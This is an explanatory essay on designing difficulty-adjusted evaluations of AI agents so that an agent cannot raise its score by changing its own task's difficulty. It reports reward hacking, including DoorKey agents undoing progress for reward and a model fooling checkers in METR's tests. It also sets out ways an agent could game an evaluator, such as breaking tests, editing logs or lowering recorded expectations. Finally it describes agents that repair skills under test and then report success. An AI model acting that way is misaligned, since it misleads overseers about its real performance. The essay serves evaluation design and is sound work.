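Ge and colleagues subtracted the mean in every run and varied only the division. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics problems, the runs performed equally well for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, dividing by each question's standard deviation was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the lead later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, there was no clear difference. On a harder training set, the division seemed to help the larger model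 too, but they tested this on new questions with only one run.

These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' analysis of the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation does shift weight between questions, but the shift may be worth accepting if training also becomes faster. The smaller model did better with this division even on its plain success rate, which training without the division is supposed to maximize. The experiments provide no evidence in favour of dividing by answer length.

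To keep the step sizes without shifting the weights, Ge and colleagues propose choosing questions in proportion to their standard deviation and then dividing by it. A question with four correct answers out of eight comes up 1.5 times as often as one with a single correct answer, but each appearance counts two-thirds as much, so the two effects cancel on average. In the experiment where the division alone made no clear difference, this version had a small lead over training without the division. Ge and colleagues attribute the lead partly to no longer choosing questions the model has already solved.

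## Tasks in which earlier steps set the difficulty of later ones

GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so every answer has the same starting point. In a long task, only the first step has a shared starting point. After one edit to a repository, the agent faces a situation it helped create. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early wrong assumption or faulty code edit can stay in an agent's working material, where later steps reuse it as if it were correct. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a muddled first answer may get a muddled follow-up question, and an evaluator who adjusts for difficulty will then expect less of the second answer.

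Suppose the coding agent gets ten tickets in a clean repository. It scores 80 on the first ticket but breaks ten tests, and then scores 65 on each of the other nine. Reference agents average 80 in a clean repository and 60 with ten failing tests. If the evaluator adjusts for the number of tests failing at the start of each ticket, the agent's adjusted score is 0 on the first ticket and +5 on each of the others, or +45 in total. But a reference agent would have scored 135 points more on the whole queue. The number of failing tests is a prior feature for each ticket, but it is an affected feature for the whole queue because the agent broke those tests while working on the first ticket.

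### Crediting each step with the change it makes

Suppose a reference agent would have a 0.8 chance of completing a two-step task from the starting point. The evaluated agent takes a careless first step that lowers this chance to 0.3, but it completes the task anyway. Judged only against the state the agent faced, the second step scores 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. To account for the carelessness, the evaluator must also score the first step, which gets 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The total is then +0.2, which is the result (1) minus the starting expectation (0.8).

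This works for any number of steps. Write V(s) for the total score that a reference agent would still expect to earn from state s, and $r_t$ for the score earned at step t. Each step's credit is its own score plus the change in V:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \big[r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t + V(s_N) - V(s_0)$$

Each step begins in the state where the previous one ended, so every value between the first and the last appears twice in the sum with opposite signs and cancels (a telescoping sum). Nothing is left to earn after the last step, so $V(s_N)$ is zero. In the ten-ticket example, V is 800 at the start and 540 after the first ticket, so that ticket gets 80 + 540 − 800 = −180. The other nine still get +5 each, and the total is −135.

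The total can be right even if the intermediate values are wrong. If the evaluator wrongly puts the chance after the careless step at 0.1, the two steps get −0.7 and +0.9, which still add up to +0.2. Likewise, if the agent adds false failures to the log between the two steps, the first step loses whatever the second gains. But intermediate errors matter if different agents do different steps, or if the evaluator scores only some of the steps. The starting value matters in every case. An agent that gets the evaluator to record a 0.5 chance at the start instead of 0.8 raises its total from +0.2 to +0.5.

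Developers use similar credits in training. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a model to score an agent's steps both by the chance of eventual success and by how much each step changes that chance. In its example, an agent has to post something on a website. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page it wants, but it can't post without logging in. V should therefore measure the chance of success rather than how close the agent seems to be to its goal.

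*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) scores each step of a model's reasoning by the change in average accuracy between adjacent steps. The change was zero at most steps, which provided little training signal, so the method also credits steps that seem to have no effect for changes that occur a few steps later. This provides more feedback, but the credits may no longer add up to the final result minus the result expected at the start.

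### Loops of damage and repair

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent points for every increase in the chance of success, V, but subtracts nothing when V falls. The agent can break something, which lowers V from 0.8 to 0.3, and then fix it and gain 0.5 points. Doing this ten times earns 5 points, while finishing the task earns 1. If the evaluator instead scores each step by the change in V, including decreases, every round earns −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

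This problem arose long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for driving towards a goal, with no penalty for driving away. The bicycle learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of course slides, quotes their account and reduces the problem to a row of states in which each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, one move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = +1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If each move back also loses 3 points, the round trip earns −2, the same as with no bonus at all. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a robot footballer that is rewarded for reaching the ball and learns to vibrate against it instead of trying to score.

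*ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that paying differences is the only way to rule out such loops when the reward depends only on progress before and after a step. Let F(φ, ψ) be the reward for moving from progress φ to progress ψ, and suppose that every sequence that returns to its starting point earns zero in total. The loops 0 → φ → ψ → 0 and 0 → ψ → 0 then both earn zero, and subtracting one from the other gives

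$$F(\varphi,\psi) = F(0,\psi) - F(0,\varphi)$$

So the reward is the difference between two values of one function.

Rewarding the current level of progress at every step fails this test even if nothing gets broken. Suppose a run has 20 steps and the final answer accounts for 20% of progress. An agent that completes everything but the answer in the first step, and then waits, earns 20 × 0.8 = 16. An agent that progresses steadily and answers at the end earns only 10.5.

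*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a loop of this kind in a simulation, where some agents undid their own progress for reward. In DoorKey, a small grid world with a locked door and a key, these agents learned to collect reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping an object. The number that did so depended on a reward setting the paper calls growth. At the two lowest values, none of 20 training runs ended this way, compared with 4 of 20 at 1/60 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. DoorKey is a toy environment and the reward rule was unusual, so these results are weak evidence about coding agents.

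### Extra rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed when it is safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. This addition does not change which strategies are optimal.

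The reason is that the potentials telescope, and what is left over is −Φ(s) for the state in which the agent now finds itself. With Q(s, a) for the best total the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, the shaped version is

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The same amount is subtracted from every action, so their ranking doesn't change, just as a fixed baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient. The step credits above are a special case with Φ = V and γ = 1.

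The theorem holds only if the potential depends on the state and not on how the agent got there. With no discounting (γ = 1), the task must also be certain to end whatever the agent does, with no rewards after that. Conversely, any extra reward that doesn't have this form changes the optimal strategy in some environment, as Parr explains, but it may be harmless in the environment at hand. A badly chosen potential doesn't change what is optimal, but it can slow learning.

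*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) adds the condition that the final state must have zero potential in tasks that can end in more than one state. Otherwise the agent keeps $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, where N is the number of steps, and this amount depends on where it finishes. In the paper's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. A coding agent has a similar incentive if its potential is the number of passing tests and the evaluator doesn't reset this to zero at the end. It may leave a ticket unfinished to avoid breaking tests that already pass.

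*HarnessMDP* (2026) applies the zero-ending rule to software that controls language-model agents, and notes that bonuses for particular patterns of action can change which strategy is best. *Tev* (2026) deliberately breaks the rule. Its potential reaches 1 only when the agent passes the task's final check, and an agent that fails keeps the credit for partial progress. This provides a training signal on tasks that a model almost never completes. Any run that passes still outscores any run that fails, but maximizing the average score can still favor a certain failure over a chance of passing. For example, an agent would choose a failure that is certain to score 0.6 over equal chances of scoring 1 and 0.1, which average 0.55.

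### How a model's earlier mistakes affect its later steps

To set V for the middle of a task, an evaluator has to know how much earlier mistakes lower the chance of success. This is hard to estimate from ordinary records, because a model that has made many mistakes was probably working on a harder task, so researchers run controlled experiments in which they write the history themselves.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, yet even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If a model were right 99% of the time at every turn, independently of earlier turns, it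 would take about 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors didn't automatically make later answers wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they also got worse as errors were added. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that models trained to continue a text also continue its mistakes.

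The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current systems reason this way. The task is also artificial, with only one right action per turn, although Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks.

An agent that uses tools also leaves its mistakes in files and databases. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the history and the real state separately in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it wrote to a database, kept or undid the write, and made the agent's history report either success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each combination on 65 tasks. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

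| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The write is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| The write is present | 48.9% | 38.5% |

A false report of success lowered the completion rate by 16.9 percentage points compared with a true report of failure. When the write was present, the report of success raised the completion rate by 10.4 points. The difference between the two effects is 27.3 points (97.5% interval 14.2 to 41.5), and it was significantly above zero at that level in six of the eight models eventually tested. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because only the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed.

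In a second benchmark, the agent had already saved a wrong value. When a note with the correct value was added, the next model got 66% of the remaining items right, compared with 51% after a note with no content. But when the researchers rewrote the history to look as if the agent had saved the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. A false record can therefore make the remaining work actually harder, as well as making it look harder.

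Mismatches like the ones the researchers created also arise naturally. In the runs that supplied the second benchmark's starting points, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, a value confirmed as saved in the agent's own history was still wrong. An evaluator who counts only failing tests would miss this source of difficulty.

How often agents recover from errors varies a lot. *ReflectPO* (2026) used an AI judge to look for errors in runs by the small model Qwen3-8B, and found at least one in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on another. It reports a recovery rate of only 18.7% for erroneous steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Practice may explain the difference between these two rates, or some types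 of error may be easier to fix than others.

### Agents that repair what they are testing

An agent can also make a task easier while it works, which hides the task's difficulty. *AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from NVIDIA, describes this in tests of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent to do a particular job. A developer tests a skill by having an agent use it and checking the result. But the agent can edit files, so it may fix a faulty skill and then report that everything works. The paper calls this self-correction bias.

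In one case, a skill for dividing images into regions gave the wrong names for its own commands. The first call failed, the agent corrected the name in the script it was writing, and the simple evaluation gave the skill 100%. In another, the agent added a missing configuration entry to the skill, ran it again, and awarded it 100% on criteria the agent had written after seeing the corrected output.

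AEVAL requires the criteria to be written before the run. A separate agent does the grading, and it can see the outputs and a log of the run but can't change anything. A criterion met only because of a repair counts as failed. Under the new procedure, the image skill had three errors on the first attempt and two repairs, and it failed the criterion that the command names work without modification. In two short test runs of another skill, the agent running it made five repairs in one and six in the other.

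The evidence consists mostly of single cases, and Anand and colleagues leave a full quantitative study for later. They also acknowledge that the grader can misjudge which repairs were necessary. The first-attempt rule is right for a developer who wants to know whether the skill has defects. Someone whose own agent would make the same repairs every time may care more about the final result, including the time the repairs take.

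When the agent is being evaluated, it should get credit for its repairs, which is another reason to count the failing tests at hand-over.

### The search for a documented AI case

A brief search found no documented case of an AI system raising the measured difficulty of its task to gain credit, though it could easily have missed one. The DoorKey agents come closest, but they exploited a reward for repeated actions rather than an adjustment for difficulty.

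*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a method that puts bugs into working code and trains a solver agent to repair them. The solver's failed repairs can become new bugs for it to work on, so it influences the difficulty of its later tasks. But it gets the same reward for passing all the tests however hard the bug is, so it has no reason to make a harder one on purpose.

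*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to get reward, into two overlapping kinds: exploiting a flawed scoring rule and exploiting gaps in the environment. Breaking tests to lower the expected score would be an example of the first, and editing the test log would be closer to the second. Researchers have documented many cases of reward hacking, so the lack of known cases involving difficulty is probably due more to a lack of opportunity than to agents holding back. An agent that can fool the checker directly, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in METR's tests, gains more that way than by lowering expectations. An agent also can benefit from extra difficulty only if its evaluator adjusts for something that changes during the run.

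## Measuring difficulty before the system acts or apart from it

An agent can't gain from causing damage if its actions can't change the score expected of it. Several designs achieve this, but they differ in their drawbacks and in what they miss.

### Freezing the features at assignment

The cheapest design is to measure the difficulty features when the system gets the task, and to ignore later changes. For the coding agent, the evaluator runs the test suite once before granting access and keeps the result where the agent can't edit it. In the linear model, this hand-over count is $D_0 = 10 + U + V$, and the average score for a given count is

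$$E[Y \mid A, D_0] = (t - bd)A - bD_0 - kL(D_0 - 10)$$

The coefficient on A is the total effect, which is −1 with the earlier numbers. Among repositories that arrive with ten failing tests, for example, reference agents average 60 and the new agent averages 59. The allowance is still 1 point per failing test, but the agent can no longer increase it by breaking tests, because that doesn't change the hand-over count. The evaluator can therefore use whichever allowance predicts best. If the agent works through a queue, the evaluator has to take the count before the first ticket and use it for every ticket.

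The US admissions measure that Lipska and colleagues describe uses this design. It covers 4.66 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over with at least two of nine chronic conditions, and 58,435 clinicians or clinician groups. Its model predicts unplanned admissions from age and 47 variables for illness and frailty.

Suppose two clinicians start the year with similar patients, and a model uses the patients' conditions at that point to predict 40 admissions for each clinician. One keeps the patients' diabetes under control and has 30 admissions, while the other lets it get worse and has 50. Their ratios of actual to predicted admissions are 0.75 and 1.25. If the model used the patients' conditions at the end of the year instead, it might predict 32 admissions for the first clinician and 48 for the second. The ratios would be 0.94 and 1.04, and most of the difference in care would disappear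 from the scores.

Adjusting for a feature may excuse poor care even if the clinician can't change that feature. Patients poor enough to qualify for Medicaid as well as Medicare had 44% more admissions than other patients, or 11% more after adjustment for age, illness and frailty. If typical clinicians treat poor patients worse, an expected score that adjusts for poverty makes worse treatment the standard. CMS decided to adjust for the deprivation of the patient's area and for a local shortage of specialists, but not for Medicaid eligibility. One argument for leaving out Medicaid eligibility was that clinicians may be able to reduce the risk associated with it. The choice made little difference, since including it would have moved 14.4% of the scores by one tenth of the ranking and almost none by more.

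Technology companies use frozen features in online experiments, where they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced the standard method, known as CUPED. It takes a measure X from before the experiment, such as how much each user searched in the previous month, and corrects the difference in outcomes between the two groups:

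$$(\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0) - \theta(\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_0)$$

The version of the product a user gets can't affect what they did the month before, so the two averages of X differ only by chance. The correction therefore adds no bias for any fixed θ. With the best θ, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and the outcome. On the search engine Bing, CUPED cut the variance by about 50%, so about half as many users give the same precision.

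In *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain that fitting one θ to the whole sample, as is common, can increase the estimate's variance if the new product affects some users more than others. At ByteDance, this method more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments. Zhang and colleagues recommend fitting a separate θ for each group.

### Assigning tasks at random

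If the evaluator assigns tasks at random, the estimates are unbiased with or without difficulty adjustment, and adjustment is needed only for precision. Suppose ticket scores in the coding example have a variance of 32, of which the hand-over count accounts for 16, other properties of the repository for 4, and luck in the individual run for 12. To estimate the difference between two agents with a standard error of 0.4 points, the evaluator needs 400 repositories per agent without adjustment and 200 when adjusting for the hand-over count.

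*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR that used this design. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The forecasts were the difficulty feature, and the analysis used them only to reduce noise. The AI tools made the tasks take 19% longer, although the developers had expected them to save 24% of the time.

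Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks before random assignment because AI can change what counts as a task. For example, a developer with an AI tool may split the same work into more pull requests and seem more productive in a study that counts pull requests.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for tasks that enter the trial. In an update on its later work, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. A participant in the original trial wrote on the forum LessWrong (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*) that they had also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The missing tasks are probably those on which AI helps most, so METR considers its newer estimate a likely lower bound on the benefit to these developers. It also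 notes that this selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks.

The same thing could happen with the coding agent. Suppose the new agent is 10 points better than the reference agent on daunting tickets and 2 points better on routine ones, and the company has equal numbers of each, so the average advantage is 6 points. If managers withhold the daunting tickets from the trial for fear that the reference agent will get them, the measured advantage is only 2 points. To prevent this, the evaluator could draw tickets from a backlog that managers wrote before they knew about the trial.

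The evaluator also has to decide whether to randomize tickets or whole repositories. If two agents take random tickets in the same repository, each has to work with whatever the other has broken. Lasting damage then lowers both agents' scores, so it has little effect on the difference between them. Randomly assigning whole repositories to agents avoids this but requires more repositories. The evaluator can also restore a saved copy before every ticket, but then the trial can't measure how damage builds up.

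In a small trial, one agent may get harder repositories by chance. For trials in which people work with AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring participants' expertise beforehand and, if there are fewer than 500 participants, randomizing within groups of similar people. For coding agents, the evaluator can group repositories with similar hand-over counts and give each agent half of every group. The guidelines also recommend recording the random seed and who did the randomization, which makes it harder to change the assignment later.

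### Taking difficulty from people, other systems or the task text

An evaluator who can't randomize can still measure difficulty using a source that the evaluated system doesn't influence, such as the time skilled people take on the same tasks. Timing people is expensive, since one person's work on a two-hour task costs $300 at the $150 an hour that Becker and colleagues paid. Human times may also be a poor guide to difficulty for an AI system, because a task that takes a person a long time may be easy for the system, or the reverse.

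Another option is to use other systems' results. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, collected results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, covering areas such as coding, mathematics and web navigation. They fitted a model from educational testing called item response theory, which gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β:

$$P(\text{agent } a \text{ solves task } t) = \text{logistic}(\theta_a - \beta_t)$$

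In the model, an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty, β, equals its ability. The model estimates ability and difficulty together, so a task doesn't look easy merely because only strong agents tried it. If the evaluator leaves the judged agent's own runs out of the fit, that agent can't influence β directly, but its developer still might. Submitting several deliberately weak agents could make tasks look harder, at least if the model overestimated their ability.

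New tasks have no results yet, and Krsteski and Meyer estimate that running each of 100 tasks ten times would take about 100 million tokens. Predicting β from the task descriptions takes about 4 million, so they tried that instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads each task and reasons about it in writing, and smaller models then measure how predictable each word of that reasoning is. A regression predicts β from these measurements and others, such as the structure and length of the description.

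The predictions were only moderately accurate. Their rank correlation with the fitted difficulties (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for no relation) was 0.399 when the regression was trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 for a benchmark left out of training. Description length alone gave correlations of 0.086 and 0.101. By the CUPED formula, a feature that correlates at 0.4 with the score cuts the variance by only 16%.

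Evaluators can easily overrate such a predictor. A common check measures how often a successful attempt gets a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one, and guessing scores 0.5. Krsteski and Meyer found that giving every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because stronger agents succeed more often on any set of tasks.

A description also can't show every reason why a task is hard. One coding task in the collection omitted information that the agents needed. The predictor rated its difficulty as about average for its benchmark, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. An agent that got many tasks like this would look bad if its expected score came from the text. Other systems' results would have shown that the task was nearly impossible, but not whether it was hard or broken.

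Inaccurate predictions do less harm in a randomized trial. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, reanalysed an experiment in which publishers made randomly chosen scientific papers free to read, to see whether this increased citations. They gave a small language model pairs of abstracts and asked which paper would get more citations and which was better on ten qualities such as writing. They used the answers as difficulty features for 1,248 papers from five journals. For papers in *Science*, the gain in precision was equivalent to having almost 50% more papers. The gain was 3% in an algebra curriculum trial that already had pupils' earlier test scores, and there was no gain in a study of repeat arrests.

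The estimates are unbiased even if the predictions are bad, as long as the predictions don't depend on which group a paper was in. Lowe and colleagues warn that the language model might have seen the citation counts during training, which would make its predictions post-treatment variables even though it was given only the abstracts. Two indirect checks gave no sign of this. The same risk arises in evaluating coding agents if the predictor was trained on a later version of the repository, because that version includes the agent's work. The predicted difficulty is also an affected feature if the agent writes or edits the ticket descriptions used for the prediction.

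### Running a reference system from the same starting state

The evaluator can give a reference agent an exact copy of the repository and the same tickets, then use its score as the expected score. This avoids having to predict difficulty. In the earlier ten-ticket example, comparing the two agents' scores gives the evaluated agent's total effect of −135, and the evaluator doesn't have to know that failing tests were the cause.

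This also accounts for hidden disorder, because both agents start with the same tangled code. In the example with a variance of 32, the only remaining variation comes from luck in the individual runs. A standard error of 0.4 points then requires 150 repositories shared by both agents, compared with 200 separate ones for each agent when the evaluator adjusts for the hand-over count.

The evaluator has to make the copy before the evaluated agent does anything. If the reference agent started halfway through the queue, its results would show how well it copes with the evaluated agent's damage. The evaluator also has to choose a reference agent of suitable ability. If it fails or solves almost every ticket, its results give little information about which tickets are harder.

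The main drawback is having to do all the work twice, including the reviewing. The reviewers shouldn't know which agent wrote what, or their opinion of the agents may affect the scores. Some settings also can't be copied. A company can duplicate its code but not its customers, and a hospital can't duplicate its patients. If the evaluator can directly set the feature that the systems affect, as Han did with target answer lengths, giving every system the same settings may make the conditions equal with less work.

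### Path-specific objectives in training

A developer may want to train a system to work in a changing environment without rewarding it for certain changes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a reward for this purpose. The developer first marks part of the environment, such as a user's political opinions, as delicate, meaning that it is easy to manipulate and that it is unclear how changes in it should be rewarded. Training then calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part had followed a default course that doesn't depend on the action.

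They demonstrate this in a small simulated world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the training calculation assumes that the person is still on the path, so pushing earns nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

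The developer can choose the default course in three ways:

- Simulate what would have happened under a trusted policy, such as the reference agent's. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice.
- Use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes by itself.
- Keep it at its current value, which is the simplest choice and works if it normally changes little.

The reward gives the agent no reason to change the delicate part, because the calculation ignores any change the agent makes to it. For the same reason, it gives the agent no reason to protect it. In the coding example, suppose the developer treats the number of failing tests as delicate and keeps it at the hand-over value of ten. The table compares this with the two ordinary adjustments:

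| How training calculates the reward | Break two tests | Repair two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Actual quality minus the score expected from failing tests at scoring | +1 | −1 |
| Quality and expected score both calculated as if ten tests were failing | 0 | 0 |
| Actual quality minus the score expected from failing tests at hand-over | −1 | +1 |

With the path-specific reward, the agent won't break tests on purpose, but it has no reason to check what its changes break if it can finish faster without checking. The method is safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. A test suite isn't stable, because careless edits often break tests. For failing tests, it is better to block only their influence on the expected score, as the hand-over count does. A path-specific objective would make more sense for the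 reviewers' standards, because the agent shouldn't try to lower them and the developer may not want it to try to raise them either.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system, whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. All three defaults slowed the drift in users' tastes without appreciably reducing accuracy. Some drift continued, as it did even under random recommendations. An accurate system repeatedly shows people the same topics, which changes their tastes whether or not the system gains from the change.

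The calculation usually requires a simulator because, except for effects within a single step, experiments alone can't show what reward the agent would have earned if only the delicate part had been different. The developer also has to decide which parts of the environment are delicate, which may be as much an ethical question as a technical one.

### Shocks that arrive after the measurement

The main objection to prior features is that they miss real difficulties that arise later. Suppose a software library's maintainer withdraws it a week after hand-over, making eight tests fail in half of the repositories. Each failing test lowers the score by half a point, so the affected agents score 4 points lower through no fault of their own. The hand-over count doesn't reflect this. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* similarly notes that in online experiments, data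 collected during the experiment can be much more closely related to the outcome than earlier data.

If the company assigned the repositories at random, the shock adds noise but no bias. It raises the remaining variance from 16 to 20, so the evaluator needs 250 repositories per agent instead of 200. That is a small drawback compared with the 2-point bias from adjusting for failing tests at scoring time. But if an agent works in only one repository and its contract depends on the result, it may lose the contract through bad luck, and a larger sample of other agents' work would not reduce that risk.

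An outside record of the shock can solve this problem if the agent can influence neither the shock nor the record. The public notice that the library is gone meets this condition if the agent didn't cause the withdrawal. So does a cloud provider's outage log, unless the agent's work can overload the provider's servers. The evaluator also has to apply the correction to every agent, including those that did well despite the shock. If agents can choose which shocks to report, they will report only the ones that excuse a bad result.

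The evaluator should record that the shock happened, but not how much damage it did in the agent's own repository, because that damage depends partly on whether the agent made the code more or less dependent on the library. The evaluator can measure the shock separately by removing the library from the saved hand-over copy and rerunning the tests there. If eight more tests fail, the expected score should fall by 4 points. An agent that had made its code robust enough that only two more tests fail would then get credit for the other six.

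The usual allowance of 1 point per failing test would be too generous here, because half of it reflects hidden disorder, and the withdrawal of a library isn't evidence of any. The evaluator should estimate a separate allowance from reference agents that had the same library withdrawn.

Even the time of day can serve as a record of difficulty from outside the system. In a switchback experiment, a company alternates a whole market between two versions of a service, and ordinary changes in demand can hide the difference between them. *CUPED on Steroids* (Pankratev and Arora, 2026) extends CUPED for such experiments by adding the hour of the day and several earlier values of the outcome. It also derives an upper limit on how much noise any adjustment of this kind can remove, so some shocks will remain in the score whatever the evaluator records.

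Another response is to exclude the affected outcomes. The Medicare measure doesn't count admissions for accidents or injuries, which clinicians mostly can't prevent. Excluding them works less well when clinicians could have prevented the injury, for example when a patient falls because of a badly chosen drug. If nobody outside the system recorded the shock, the best protection is to have a reference agent work at the same time on its own copy, because the library disappears for both agents.

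### Systems with a history in the same environment

A measurement from before the current evaluation may still reflect the system's earlier work. Suppose the coding agent takes over a repository with ten failing tests, breaks ten more in the first quarter and none after that. The evaluator takes a new hand-over count at the start of every quarter:

| Quarter | Failing tests at start | Expected score | Actual score | Adjusted score |
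|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Second | 20 | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Third | 20 | 50 | 55 | +5 |

The damage lowers the agent's score by 5 points once and then raises it by 5 points in every later quarter. An agent that expects to keep the contract has a reason to break tests early, much as the schools in North Carolina had a reason to hold back in the lower grades. A prior feature for one period can be an affected feature for a longer one, as with severity scores taken at admission to intensive care.

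The Medicare measure has this weakness too. A clinician who treated a patient last year may have affected which conditions the patient has at the start of this year and which ones appear on the claims. If poor care led to kidney disease last year, the model predicts more admissions this year. Some frailty variables come from claims for equipment such as wheelchairs and home oxygen, which the same clinician may have ordered.

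The measure counts new patients' admissions only from their first visit, so it already distinguishes them from patients whom the clinician saw in the previous year. An evaluator could compare the clinician's adjusted results for the two groups. If the results are much better for returning patients, earlier care or coding may have inflated their expected number of admissions. But knowing a patient for longer may also lead to better care, so a difference wouldn't prove that the adjustment is wrong.

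The most direct remedy is to keep using the measurement from before the system's first contact with the environment. In the table, the expected score would then stay at 60, and the agent would get −5 every quarter. However, an old measurement predicts less accurately over time, as other people change the code and patients get older. The company could instead move agents to new repositories at random each quarter, so that no agent benefits for long from its own damage. But agents that run on the same underlying model may make the same mistakes. If one model has worked in all of the company's repositories, moving its copies around won't produce a starting point it hasn't influenced.

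## Estimating effects when an affected feature must be used

An evaluator has to use the number of failing tests at scoring time if the only data are records of past work, with no hand-over count and no saved copy of the repository from which to get one. The evaluator also has to use it to measure how good an agent is at a given level of difficulty if the agent changes the difficulty as it works, because a hand-over count doesn't reflect those changes. Several statistical methods can use such a feature without the bias of an ordinary regression, but only under assumptions that the evaluator can't fully check from the data.

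### What each effect requires

The evaluator can estimate the total effect, which includes any damage an agent did, only if they measured everything that influenced both the choice of agent and the quality of the work. If the company assigned repositories at random, nothing influenced both, so the evaluator doesn't need these measurements.

Estimating the controlled direct effect, which compares the agents' skill at a set number of failing tests, also requires the evaluator to have measured everything that influences both the number of failing tests and the quality. Random assignment doesn't remove this requirement, because the company randomized the agents and not the number of failing tests. In the linear model used earlier, hidden disorder influences both, so the evaluator needs a measure of it, such as a rating of how tangled the code is.

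The evaluator also has to choose the number of failing tests at which to compare the agents. The natural direct effect avoids this choice by holding the number of failing tests in each repository at what the reference agent would have left. But *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) explains that this effect relies on an assumption about how quality under one agent relates to the failing tests under the other, and nobody can observe both in the same repository. The assumption fails if the agent affects something that influences both the failing tests and the quality, for example by tangling the code. A statistical test can show that a recorded variable plays this role, but it can't rule out unrecorded ones.

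### Sequential g-estimation

Sequential g-estimation estimates the controlled direct effect in two steps. The first step estimates how much each failing test lowers quality. The second adds that loss back to every score and compares the agents on the adjusted scores. *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) introduced the method to political scientists from biostatistics, where Vansteelandt had described it in 2009.

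In the coding example, the new agent breaks two more tests than the reference agent, each failing test really costs half a point, and the agents are otherwise equally good. If the evaluator has measured disorder, the steps are:

1. Regress quality on the agent, the number of failing tests and disorder. The coefficient on failing tests is −0.5, so the estimated cost $\hat{b}$ is 0.5.
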